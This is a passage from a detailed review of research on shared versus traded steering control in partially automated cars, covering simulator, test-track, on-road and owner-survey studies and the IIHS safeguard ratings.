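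The ranking therefore changes somewhere below 75 percent reliability. For example, it would change at 68 percent if drivers crashed in 90 percent of adversarial cases with strong guidance, and at 69 percent if they crashed in half of those cases with weak guidance. No carmaker could sell emergency steering that drove into oncoming traffic a quarter of the time, so for real emergencies the estimate strongly favors leaving the driver out.

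But it covers only real emergencies. A system that constantly monitors the road can also swerve when nothing is wrong, and a driver whose wheel is disconnected can't stop it. Suppose that for every 1,000 real emergencies there were 320 false alarms in which the automation steered into traffic. That would make 330 wrong interventions and 990 correct ones, the same proportion as at 75 percent reliability. The advantage over shared control could then disappear. Most false alarms would be less dangerous than steering into traffic, but real emergencies are rare, so a system has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to prevent a collision. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, who tested several designs for automatic emergency steering at the German Aerospace Center, consider it important that drivers can control false activations and override the system.

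The estimate also leaves out cases where the automation does nothing, which may be a more likely error than steering into oncoming traffic. An alert driver with a connected steering wheel can still avoid the pedestrian in these cases, so including them would make shared control look better.

Abbink had already excluded such emergencies from his case for shared control, and the results don't really contradict him. They show that a driver's hands can interfere with the automation in the last second before a collision, but not whether a driver who has been steering for the previous hour is more likely to notice a silent failure. A car could also share the steering until an emergency and then disconnect the wheel.

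### Handing the steering back gradually

Shared control might also be useful for a few seconds after more advanced automation reaches its limits. Level 3 and Level 4 automation won't be active everywhere, so drivers will often have to take the steering back, as Cruden's *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021) explains. Cruden, which makes driving simulators, supported the research, which van Dintel first reported in a master's thesis at Delft, *Highly Automated Driving* (2019).

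Thirty people played *Angry Birds* on a touchscreen while automation drove them down a three-lane highway at 100 km/h. Occasionally, a stationary vehicle appeared ahead, a warning sounded, and they had 5 or 7 seconds to take over and change lanes. Under traded control, they regained full control of the steering as soon as they intervened, whereas under shared control, the automation switched to weaker guidance and kept helping with the lane change.

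Shared control couldn't make drivers react sooner, because it began only after they had intervened. With 5 seconds' warning, they took an average of 1.98 seconds to react in the shared control condition and 2.07 seconds in the traded control condition. With 7 seconds' warning, the averages were 2.69 and 2.55 seconds.

Once they were steering, drivers with shared control steered off the collision course earlier, with less sideways acceleration and more consistent paths, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. Overall, drivers rated the two methods about equally useful and satisfying.

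The smaller gap probably arose because the controller's reference trajectory always took 4 seconds to change lanes. A driver who reacted 2 seconds into a 5-second warning had only 3 seconds left, so the motor was still guiding her through the lane change when she reached the vehicle. If she tried to turn more sharply, the motor resisted, and torque conflict was indeed higher with 5 seconds' warning than with 7. Van Dintel suggests further research on a path that adapts to the situation. A controller given the distance to the obstacle could at least shorten the lane change to fit the time available.

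A logging error complicates the comparison. Under traded control, 150 takeovers were supposed to give drivers 7 seconds of warning, but in 45 of them the warning came 2 seconds late. Van Dintel moved these to the 5-second group, which left the two methods with unequal numbers of cases.

Drivers hit the stationary vehicle four times under traded control and once under shared control, out of 300 takeovers with each method. Five collisions are too few to attribute the difference to shared control. In all five, the driver failed to respond to the warning in time. The two methods were identical until the driver took the wheel, so the guidance in shared control couldn't help a driver who was still looking at the game.

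## Studies on test tracks and public roads

Simulator sessions last minutes, and nobody can get hurt in them. Studies in real vehicles can involve real consequences or follow people for weeks, but very few compare shared control with traded control. On a test track, drivers preferred shared control when they disagreed with the automation about how closely to pass a parked car. On public roads, people who spent a month with a car that could steer itself became more distracted, even though the car required them to keep their hands on the wheel.

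### Passing a parked car

Petermeijer, Abbink, de Winter and two other researchers compared the two methods in a real car on a test track. According to de Winter and colleagues, the same control algorithm guided the car with both methods. This makes the comparison fairer than most, because neither method had better automation. The automation's path passed close to a parked car.

Under traded control, drivers responded by taking over, which turned the automation off. Under shared control, they could move the car over without turning the automation off, but they felt the motor pushing back. They preferred shared control, although Petermeijer expects both to be annoying.

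Trading control annoys the driver because she loses the automation's help until it is back on, while sharing control annoys her because she has to push against the motor for as long as she disagrees with the path. That effort lasts only a few seconds when she passes one parked car. On a street with cars parked along its whole length, she might have to push all the way, and could easily prefer trading instead.

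De Winter and colleagues don't say how many people drove or how strong their preference was, and in 2022 they listed the study as a manuscript in preparation. The study also tested comfort more than engagement. A parked car is easy to see, so the drivers knew what they disagreed with. The study doesn't show whether sharing control would have helped them notice a silent failure.

### Soldiers driving a robot

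An earlier comparison produced results unfavorable to shared control, although it didn't involve a car or a steering wheel. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 13 US soldiers drove a four-wheeled robot along about 3.3 kilometers of desert road in Texas. A 2010 paper led by Metcalfe, a member of the team, probably covers the same experiment. De Winter and colleagues cite that paper as one of the few side-by-side comparisons.

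The soldiers sat in another moving vehicle and watched the video from the robot's camera. They completed two runs in each of three modes:

- With direct control, they drove the robot with a joystick throughout.
- With traded control, the robot followed a planned route by itself. When a soldier needed to intervene, he stopped it, switched to the joystick, and handed control back afterwards.
- With the "steerable waypoint", he moved a target point 20 to 60 meters ahead of the robot, and the robot worked out its own path to that point.

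Some obstacles were traffic cones too short for the robot's sensors to detect, so the soldiers had to steer around them in every mode.

| Average per obstacle | Direct control | Traded control | Steerable waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to get past (s) | 19.6 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Time at a standstill (s) | 0.02 | 2.78 | 0.73 |
| Distance from an expert's path (m) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 2.25 |

With the waypoint, the robot spent much less time standing still than under traded control, as the designers had wanted. But it took longer to get past each obstacle and strayed almost twice as far from the path. The soldiers complained of "fighting the bot". They rated the waypoint 4 out of 10 and the joystick 9, and ten of the 13 found it easier to intervene with the joystick.

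The soldiers also had worse situation awareness with the waypoint, on one measure. During each run, they answered questions over the radio, some of which were about what would happen next, such as how long the robot would take to reach a certain area. They took an average of 12.8 seconds to answer those with the waypoint and 8.8 seconds with traded control.

Alban and colleagues put much of this down to training. The soldiers had half a day to learn a system they never fully understood, and as tank drivers they were used to controlling a vehicle directly. The waypoint is also a doubtful example of shared control. The soldier chose where the robot should go and the robot determined how to get there, which is close to what Ferrell and Sheridan meant by supervision. He had to judge from video what the robot was doing with his input, whereas he would have felt it through a haptic steering wheel.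 The experiment is a good reason not to assume that people will work well with automation just because both are active at once, but it provides hardly any evidence about haptic guidance.

### Guidance in a real truck

In simulators, guidance reliably helps people keep to their lane. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Haptic lane-keeping assistance for truck driving*, tested whether this holds in a real truck, where there is less room for error. The truck was 2.5 meters wide and the lane 3.6 meters, leaving 55 centimeters on each side. Fifteen Volvo employees drove it around a 6.3-kilometer test track near Gothenburg, with adaptive cruise control holding the speed at 85 km/h.

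They drove without guidance and with three versions of it. Each version predicted where the truck would be in 0.6 seconds:

- Single-bandwidth guidance applied a constant 1.5 Nm when the truck was going to be at least 40 centimeters from the middle of the lane.
- Double-bandwidth guidance started at the same distance, but kept pushing until the predicted error was below 15 centimeters.
- Continuous guidance responded to any error, and stiffened as the error grew. If the truck was parallel to the lane, the torque was 0.24 Nm for a predicted error of 10 centimeters and 2.1 Nm for 50 centimeters.

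On one lap with each version, the drivers also had to search for the largest circle among many on a tablet, which took their eyes off the road.

All three versions kept the truck closer to the middle of the lane and reduced lane departures, by similar amounts. Drivers found continuous guidance more satisfying and easier to use than the single-bandwidth version, although Roozendaal and colleagues had expected it to be less popular and to work better than the others. People in the 32-person simulator experiment had also preferred continuous guidance, so this preference seems to carry over to a real vehicle.

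Lane-keeping assistance also reduced lane departures among visually distracted car drivers in an earlier road study that Roozendaal and colleagues cite. These results make it fairly likely that guidance improves lane keeping outside the simulator. But the truck drivers all worked for Volvo, already knew driver-assistance systems, and drove only a few laps with each version. No driver supervised an automated truck for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether sharing control keeps people more engaged than supervising does.

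### A month with Pilot Assist

De Winter cites Volvo's Pilot Assist, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as a commercial example of haptic shared control. If it is shared control, its drivers should stay engaged. Researchers have followed some of them for long enough to check whether they do.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for a month and filmed them driving. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting the controls on the console, after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected these figures after it found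 errors in how the researchers had coded the S90 footage and had all of it recoded. The corrected increases were larger than those it had first announced.

The figures are ratios, so readers can't tell from them how often drivers let go. If drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.1 percent of the time at first, a 17-fold increase would bring that to 1.7 percent. With only ten drivers, one or two could also have strongly influenced the result.

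A later study makes the rise in distraction more credible. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 people who each drove an S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three-year study, first the lane centering and then the attention reminders, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups, who drove before, between and after the updates.

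Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves and fiddled with electronics more with Pilot Assist on than without it. The first two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The last group's distraction was about equally high in both halves, at more than 30 percent of the time they used the system. This group had the newest attention reminders, but the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove a lot on highways, so they couldn't attribute differences between the groups to the software.

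The drivers chose when to turn on Pilot Assist. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may wait for a quiet stretch of highway, turn on the system, and then eat. In that case, some of the distraction would have happened anyway, at a relatively safe moment. This explains the growth over the month less well, unless drivers also became choosier about when to use the system.

De Winter and colleagues' claim that Pilot Assist increases workload compared with manual driving comes from an on-road study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2018), which gave an additional task to drivers with and without experience of partial automation. De Winter and colleagues attribute part of the extra workload to the status lights and the hands-on-wheel warnings. A system can be demanding to supervise properly and still be easy to neglect, which may explain why some drivers found time to groom themselves. Drivers who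 stop checking the lights avoid much of the work, but they are no longer supervising the system.

### Whether Pilot Assist counts as sharing

Pilot Assist can reasonably be called shared control, because a motor turns a steering wheel that the driver is supposed to be holding, so she can feel what the automation does.

But the lane centering is meant to keep the car in position without the driver's effort, so her job is to supervise. When drivers took both hands off the wheel, they weren't steering at all, and the car kept going. In the terms used earlier, the system is supervised lane centering with a rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

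So the Volvo results don't refute the claim that people who have to steer stay engaged, but they are a warning about guidance with high authority. In the simulator, strong guidance could keep an unattended car in its lane. A driver with guidance that strong could be in much the same position as the people in the S90s, regardless of what the system was called.

When the S90 drivers used adaptive cruise control without lane centering, they still had to steer. In its original article, IIHS reported that they were less likely to be disengaged in this mode than when driving manually, and that this barely changed over the month. This fits the idea that having to steer keeps people involved. However, only four of the ten drivers used cruise control alone once they knew the systems, and they didn't use it often. The finding also comes from footage that the researchers later had to recode, and IIHS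 didn't say in its correction whether it still holds.

### Hands on the wheel

Carmakers can use a torque sensor to check whether a driver's hands are on the wheel, and Tesla's Autopilot once relied on this alone. In a month-long study by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.

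About half of these warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. To stop a warning, drivers could turn the wheel slightly, tap the turn-signal stalk or move a dial on the steering wheel. They got better at this between the first week and the fourth. Initial reminders became 26 percent more frequent per 1,000 miles, but the rate at which they escalated to stronger alerts fell by 64 percent.

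Tesla drivers looked away from the road more, did more unrelated things, and had both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each alert. They had learned to produce a small torque on request. In a shared steering experiment, the driver's torque helps steer the car, so if she stops applying it, she may notice the car drifting, depending on how strong the guidance is. A Tesla driver's nudge only satisfied the sensor, which helps explain why it did little for her attention.

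Keeping hands on the wheel may still help when the automation makes an error, even if the driver isn't paying attention. The Volvo and Tesla studies can't show whether it does, because they measured behavior during ordinary driving rather than responses to automation errors. Test tracks are especially useful for this question because researchers can't safely stage a dangerous error on a public road.

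Test tracks are also useful for checking simulator results on traded control. In simulators, drivers who take over after a period of automation tend to steer worse, respond later, and swerve more sharply, and these aftereffects seem more severe after longer periods. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues ask how far these findings apply to real-world driving. If simulators exaggerate how badly drivers resume steering, they may also exaggerate the benefit of having drivers steer throughout.

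None of these studies isolates the effect of shared steering on engagement. With Pilot Assist, a motor turns the wheel, the car controls its own speed, and the driver doesn't need to steer, so any difference from manual driving could come from any of these. Petermeijer and his colleagues came closer by using one algorithm for both modes, but they tested a disagreement that drivers could see, not the effect of growing familiarity over weeks.

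A better test would separate the effect of having to steer from that of only having to hold the wheel. Two groups would drive the same kind of car, with the same automation, for a month. Both would have to keep their hands on the wheel, but one group would have to steer with guidance while the other supervised. Each driver would then come to a test track, where the automation would fail once without alerting the driver. This would be expensive, and it would need many drivers because each can be surprised only once.

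### Low trust in lane-keeping assistance

Shared steering can't keep drivers engaged if they switch it off. De Winter cites a 2017 study by Kidd and others in which drivers had little trust in lane-keeping assistance and trusted warning systems more. He counts the low trust in lane-keeping assistance against haptic shared control, because both apply torque to the steering wheel.

But that depends on what kind of lane-keeping assistance people have used. According to Roozendaal and colleagues, some cars on sale provide continuous guidance, while others push only when the car nears the edge of the lane. Drivers in both the truck and the simulator liked this on-off guidance less. Some of the low trust may therefore come from sudden pushes rather than from sharing control, although those experiments compared types of guidance with each other, not with cruise control.

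Similar findings come from work for ANCAP, the safety-rating program for new cars in Australia and New Zealand. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* associates a poor experience with large or rapid steering changes, strong acceleration felt by the occupants, and corrections that leave the car moving sideways into further danger. Gentler guidance could avoid much of this. Deylen also lists needing more force to override the system and keep to the intended direction. This is harder to avoid, because drivers need to feel some resistance to get information through the wheel.

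## Surveys of owners

Filming drivers for a month is expensive, so those studies had between 10 and 29 drivers each. A survey can reach far more people and compare several brands. Mueller and colleagues surveyed owners to find out whether those with cooperative lane centering are more willing to take part in the steering. They released the results in November 2024, and a journal version followed in February 2025. Owners of cars with cooperative systems said they were somewhat more willing. But most owners of every brand believed their system was cooperative, which makes it hard to explain why the design would matter.

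### Four brands and three videos

Between August 2023 and March 2024, 1,260 car owners in the United States completed the survey online, about 315 for each of four brands. All drove at least once a week and used their car's partial automation at least sometimes. To screen out people who didn't know these systems well, the researchers showed respondents a picture of the dashboard display and asked them to find things like the set speed. Almost 1,500 people failed.

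| | Lane centering when the driver steers within the lane | Hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Optional on some roads |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | Required |
| GM Super Cruise | Stops, but can resume by itself | Optional on some roads |
| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | Required |

Owners watched three videos from the driver's point of view, filmed in a car of their own brand with the automation on. The car was always in the left lane of an interstate highway in Virginia. The first video showed no other vehicle nearby. In the second, the car passed a pickup that was towing a trailer and driving right along the line between the lanes. In the third, the pickup and trailer veered in and out of their lane several times, as if the driver were losing control, then settled on the line while the car passed.

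After each video, the researchers asked owners what they would do with the automation on. Owners could answer that they would not steer, would steer to stay centered, or would steer to one side of the lane. They also said how many hands they would have on the wheel and what they would do if they were driving without the automation.

### How large the differences were

Mueller and colleagues compared the Ford and Nissan owners with the GM and Tesla owners. The percentages in this table are averages of the two brands in each group:

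| | GM and Tesla | Ford and Nissan | Adjusted difference in likelihood (95% confidence interval) | Approximate odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Would steer to one side** | | | | |
| Empty road | 13.5% | 22% | +36% (+3 to +77) | 1.4 |
| Trailer on the line | 30% | 38% | +26% (+8 to +45) | 1.4 |
| Veering trailer | 33% | 42.5% | +29% (+12 to +46) | 1.5 |
| **Would have no hands on the wheel** | | | | |
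| Empty road | 8% | 7.5% | −3% (−34 to +41) | 0.97 |
| Trailer on the line | 9% | 5.5% | −40% (−61 to −9) | 0.58 |
| Veering trailer | 10% | 5% | −48% (−67 to −22) | 0.49 |

The adjusted differences for steering account for what each owner would do in the same situation without automation, and those for hands account for how often the owner usually drives hands-free.

The statistical method they used produces odds ratios, which make differences look larger than they are when the outcome is common. Mueller and colleagues therefore converted them into relative likelihoods:

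relative likelihood = OR / [(1 − P₀) + P₀ × OR]

OR is the odds ratio, and P₀ is the share of GM and Tesla owners who gave the answer in question. For steering past the veering trailer, an odds ratio of 1.5 and a P₀ of 0.33 give a relative likelihood of 1.29, or 29 percent more likely. Only the converted figures were published, so the odds ratios in the table were calculated by applying this formula in reverse to rounded percentages.

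IIHS's announcement, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), emphasized hands-free driving. It reported that owners of cooperative systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely to expect to drive hands-free past the trailer, a situation IIHS thought would worry most people. That is correct, but few owners in either group expected to do so, about 5 in 100 with cooperative systems and about 9 or 10 in 100 with other systems. The groups barely differed on the empty road, so the result applies only when a large vehicle is alongside.

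The figure is also easy to reverse by mistake. Cars.com's *Study: Partial Driving Automation May Be Teaching Drivers Wrong Behaviors* reported that owners of cooperative systems were 40 percent more likely to keep their hands on the wheel. About 91 percent of GM and Tesla owners said they would have at least one hand on the wheel next to the steady trailer, so a 40 percent increase would bring the share to 127 percent. The actual increase is about 4 percent.

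Two hands on the wheel might be a better sign of readiness than one, and the groups were almost the same on that measure. With the veering trailer, 76.5 percent of Ford and Nissan owners and 74.5 percent of GM and Tesla owners would have had both hands on the wheel.

### Steering with and without the automation

The steering results concern more people, but they show where owners want the car to be more than whether they want to steer. Mueller and colleagues grouped people who would actively steer to stay centered with people who would not steer at all. With the veering trailer, about 15 percent of Ford and Nissan owners and 18 percent of GM and Tesla owners would not have steered at all, a much smaller gap than the one for steering to one side.

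On the empty road, much of the difference seems to come from the drivers. Without automation, 28 percent of Ford and Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 17.5 percent of GM and Tesla owners. The design of the lane centering is unlikely to explain a difference that exists when it is off, unless drivers have carried over a habit from using it.

With a trailer alongside, the two groups gave very similar answers about driving without automation, so the difference that appeared with it on looks more like an effect of the design. The answers for each brand complicate this:

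| Would steer to one side | Trailer on the line, automation off | Automation on | Veering trailer, automation off | Automation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 46% | 27% | 48% | 33% |
| GM | 50% | 33% | 45% | 33% |
| Ford | 40% | 39% | 43% | 44% |
| Nissan | 56% | 37% | 54% | 41% |

If cooperative steering keeps people willing to steer, turning on the automation should change the answers of Ford and Nissan owners less than those of the others. Ford owners' answers did barely change. But the share of Nissan owners who would steer to one side fell by 19 and 13 percentage points, about as much as for Tesla and GM owners. More Nissan owners than Tesla and GM owners would steer with the automation on, mainly because more of them would also steer with it off.

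The questions differed slightly, because people imagining the drive without automation could also choose to stay behind the trailer. The pattern is the same without those who chose this. The averages are cruder than the researchers' analysis, which took account of each person's answers, but they suggest that Ford owners account for most of the apparent effect on steering.

The results for hands are more consistent across brands. Nissan and Tesla both require hands on the wheel, and with the veering trailer, 3 percent of Nissan owners and 9 percent of Tesla owners would have had no hands on it. The figures were 7 percent for Ford and 11 percent for GM, which both allow hands-free driving on some roads. The difference between Ford and GM is small enough to be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

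### What owners believe about their systems

Before showing the highway videos, the researchers showed owners a clip of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other and asked how their own system would respond. Most owners of every brand thought it would stay on. Fewer thought it would switch off and come back on by itself, and very few thought it would switch off completely, as Tesla's does. Ford owners were right more often than the others, but the answers were similar across all four brands. On average, the owners had owned their cars for more than a year.

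Most Tesla and GM owners believed that their systems stayed on when they steered, which is a problem for the most obvious explanation of the results. Mueller suggested in the IIHS announcement that drivers may be less willing to steer if "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again", but a driver who had been annoyed by this many times would presumably know that her system switches off.

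Mueller answers that cooperative steering may have an "implicit influence", meaning that it affects what drivers do regardless of how they think the system works. This is possible, since people often pick up habits without knowing where they came from. A driver might stop making small corrections because they never seem to go smoothly, without working out why. But in a survey, an influence that drivers can't describe is hard to distinguish from some other difference between Ford buyers and Tesla buyers.

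Some owners may also have understood the question differently. When Tesla drivers override the steering, the car can still control its speed, so they might reasonably say that "the system" stays on. GM's lane centering can resume without the driver pressing anything, so drivers can easily miss that it stopped.

In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite. They surveyed 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, many of whom had never used lane centering. When asked who would mainly be steering after they turned the wheel to override a partially automated car, 93.9 percent said the driver. Only five of the nine brands that Kim and colleagues checked switch off steering support in this situation.

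The two surveys are compatible, because a driver can be doing most of the steering while the support stays on. Kim and colleagues had also told people beforehand that their actions might disengage the automation, and "override" suggests a firmer movement than the gentle one in the IIHS clip. But nearly half of their respondents thought they would have to control the speed themselves after turning the wheel, which was not true of any of the nine brands.

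Many owners in the IIHS survey also misunderstood whether their system allowed hands-free driving. The Tesla and Nissan systems require hands on the wheel, but 45 percent of Tesla owners and 38 percent of Nissan owners thought their system allowed them to drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. Among owners of hands-free systems, 59 percent of GM owners and 46 percent of Ford owners thought their system was not designed for extended hands-free driving.

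Mueller and colleagues grouped owners by what their system does. To test whether beliefs matter too, they could use the existing data to compare Tesla owners who know that Autopilot switches off when the driver steers with those who think it stays on. If the trouble of reactivating it discourages steering, those who know about it should be the least willing to steer. There may be too few of them for a clear answer.

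### Intentions, brands and buyers

Respondents watched a video at home and said what they thought they would do at the wheel. Someone who says she would have both hands on the wheel next to a veering trailer has already noticed the trailer. The survey therefore can't show whether cooperative steering makes drivers more likely to notice it, which matters more for people who have got used to looking at their phones.

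The owners were not randomly assigned their cars, either. Everyone in the Ford group had an electric Mustang Mach-E or F-150 Lightning, while the Nissan group had mostly ordinary family cars. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose different systems may differ in ways that affect their answers. Their adjustments help only with the habits they asked about. Adjusting for hands-free driving could also hide part of a real effect, if cooperative steering is one reason people keep their hands on the wheel.

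Including a hands-free and a hands-on system in each group was sensible, because otherwise the effect of cooperative steering could not be separated from that of a hands-free design. But each group still had only two brands. If the four brands differed for reasons unrelated to cooperative steering, the two cooperative brands would still rank as the top two on a given question one time in six. The confidence intervals don't reflect this, because they were calculated as if the survey compared 1,260 people, when the design differs between only four brands.

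How a system resists the driver may matter too. Some lane centering stays on but pushes back so hard that drivers complain of fighting it. Mueller and colleagues could not examine this, but they consider such systems obviously noncooperative. A system that stays on with high haptic authority could discourage steering as much as one that switches off.

### An earlier survey of three systems

IIHS researchers had already found a striking difference between Nissan owners and others. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist by phone and online in 2021. They asked what people did at least sometimes with the automation on and with it off:

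| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting, on (off) | 49% (14%) | 44% (18%) | 19% (10%) |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds, on (off) | 54% (12%) | 44% (19%) | 22% (10%) |
| Both hands off for more than a few seconds, on (off) | 44% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 15% (8%) |
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |

ProPILOT Assist was the only cooperative system of the three, and the researchers suggest that this may be part of the reason, though they say the data can't be used to separate the effects of the design from those of the drivers. About 61 percent of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31 percent of the Autopilot users. Nine in ten Super Cruise users answered by phone, while most Autopilot users answered online, and people may admit different things to an interviewer than in an online survey.

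The difference in hands-free driving had also mostly disappeared by the later survey. About two-thirds of Nissan owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel at least sometimes, and a third said they did so most or all of the time, a slightly higher share than among Tesla owners. This makes it risky to attribute the 2021 results to ProPILOT Assist's steering, but it doesn't prove that Nissan owners' habits got worse, because the survey's wording and recruitment had changed.

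The 2021 survey also asked users about times when the car did something unexpected and they suddenly had to intervene. Among those who had experienced this, 77 percent of the ProPILOT Assist users and 76 percent of the Autopilot users remembered having at least one hand on the wheel the last time it happened, compared with 53 percent of the Super Cruise users. This suggests that requiring hands on the wheel affects where people keep their hands, and that cooperative steering adds little to that effect. But the percentages for ProPILOT Assist and Super Cruise are each based on the memories of only about 50 people.

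### Wanting hands on the wheel without wanting to steer

*Consumer demand for partial driving automation and hands-free driving capability* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,010 US drivers. Eighty percent wanted to use lane centering. More preferred a version that requires hands on the wheel (36 percent) than a hands-free one (27 percent).

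People who preferred hands-on lane centering were also less willing to buy the other version. In IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), about two-thirds of those who preferred hands-on lane centering or had no preference said they would buy a car with it, but fewer than half would buy a hands-free one. Among people who preferred hands-free lane centering, more than three-quarters would buy either. If people buy what they say they would, a carmaker that sold only one version would therefore lose fewer customers with the hands-on one.

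This is weaker support for shared steering than it might seem, because a driver can hold the wheel while the car does all the steering. In the 2023–2024 survey, only 13 to 18 percent of owners, depending on the brand, preferred to be involved in steering, while 66 to 76 percent preferred to let the system handle things by itself. Owners of cooperative systems hardly differed from the others. The respondents had bought the technology and used it regularly, so they probably like automation more than the average driver does. They are also the drivers cooperative steering is supposed to keep engaged.

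### A stronger test

In a June 2026 conference talk, Mueller and colleagues still relied on the same 1,260 owners and claimed only that cooperative steering "may help to promote driver engagement". To test this properly, researchers would need to change the steering design without changing the car or the kind of person who drives it. A carmaker could use software to randomly give some owners of one model lane centering that stays on when they steer, and others a version that switches off. Both versions would need the same attention reminders and the same rules about hands on the wheel. Cameras and steering sensors could record what drivers do over several months.

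The test would also need about 430 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like the one in the survey, where 10 percent of one group and 5 percent of the other had no hands on the wheel. Researchers could use fewer drivers if they chose a continuous measure, such as how long each driver's hands are off the wheel. A carmaker about to switch from one design to the other could collect much of this data by releasing the update to half of its owners a few months early.

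## How cars on sale respond when the driver steers

Most owners in the IIHS survey believed that their car's lane centering stays on when they steer. Tesla and GM owners were mistaken, but drivers of most other brands would probably have been right. In March 2024, IIHS published tests of 14 partial automation systems from nine carmakers, and 11 stayed on while the driver steered gently within the lane, contrary to the common idea that most switch off as soon as the driver turns the wheel. The tests don't show that those 11 systems share the steering in the way Abbink recommends. A system can stay on but give the driver little feedback through the wheel, or it can stay on when the driver steers gently but switch off when the driver steers firmly.

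### The IIHS test

The procedure in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) imitates a driver who moves over to give a truck more room. It takes place on a straight road with clear lane markings, at the speed limit or, on a test track, at 45 mph:

1. The driver turns on the automation and keeps both hands on the wheel for at least five seconds while the car holds the middle of the lane.
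2. She gently steers to one side until the wheel nearest the lane line is within 30 centimeters of it, and keeps the car there for at least five seconds without touching the line.
3. She lets go, with her hands ready to take the wheel again, and waits to see what the car does.

She does this three times, and the worst result counts. IIHS then rates the system:

- **Good:** Lane centering stays active throughout. It can push less hard while the driver steers, and afterwards it can either hold the new position or return to the middle.
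- **Acceptable:** Lane centering suspends itself, resumes within three seconds after the driver stops steering, and clearly communicates the change.
- **Marginal:** Lane centering suspends itself and resumes just as quickly, but doesn't make the change clear.
- **Poor:** Lane centering switches off, and the driver has to reactivate it.

The maneuver is gentle because IIHS limits sideways acceleration to 0.75 meters per second squared. In a lane 3.6 meters wide, a car 1.8 meters across has 90 centimeters on each side, so the driver has to move it at least 60 centimeters. Within the limit, that takes at least about 1.8 seconds. Doing it in one second would take more than three times the acceleration. A system could therefore pass the test and still switch off when the driver swerves away from a truck coming into her lane.

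The rating also doesn't depend on how hard the system resists the driver. Lane centering with high haptic authority can get the same rating as a system that barely resists, if the test driver can hold the car near the line. Mueller and colleagues, however, would call the high-authority system noncooperative if drivers had to fight it.

### Eleven of 14 systems stayed on

The ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* include a score for cooperative steering alongside six others. This table compares it with the score for driver monitoring, which depends on whether the car can detect where the driver's eyes, head and hands are, and with the overall rating:

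| System | Cooperative steering | Driver monitoring | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate with Advanced Drive | Good | Marginal | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Good | Marginal | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Poor | Marginal |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
| Ford Adaptive Cruise Control with Lane Centering Assist | Good | Acceptable | Poor |
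| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control/Lane Following Assist | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control with Lane Tracing Assist | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz DISTRONIC with Active Steering Assist | Good | Marginal | Poor |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Volvo Pilot Assist | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor |
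| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Seven of the nine carmakers had only systems that stayed on. In January 2026, the IIHS ratings page listed the same 14 systems and no later tests.

The count doesn't reflect how many cars use each system. Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023 covered just over two million vehicles in the United States, so many drivers had one of the three exceptions. IIHS also warns that its results apply only to the models it tested, even if a carmaker uses the same system name on other cars.

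A system that stays on while the driver steers is not necessarily safe to supervise. IIHS rated 11 systems good for cooperative steering but rated nine of them poor overall, mostly because they monitored the driver badly or worked with seat belts unfastened or other safety features off. Drivers using one of the nine, Volvo's Pilot Assist, became more distracted over a month in the road studies, although IIHS may have tested a different version of the software.

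Cooperative steering also has little effect on the overall rating. IIHS gives a system 10 demerits for poor cooperative steering, compared with 30 for poor driver monitoring and 50 for poor safety features. A system needs fewer than 10 demerits to be rated good overall, so a system that makes the driver reactivate it can be rated acceptable at best. But none of the 14 overall ratings would change if IIHS dropped the category. Under the IIHS scoring rules, Super Cruise has 46 demerits and would have 36 without those for steering, so it would be rated marginal either way. The two Tesla systems have at least 110 each, and any total above 49 is rated poor.

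According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), lane centering that switches off when the driver steers can discourage physical involvement, and physical involvement can help prevent mental disengagement. The test shows only whether lane centering lets drivers take part, not whether they do or whether taking part keeps them attentive.

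### Passing the truck in four cars

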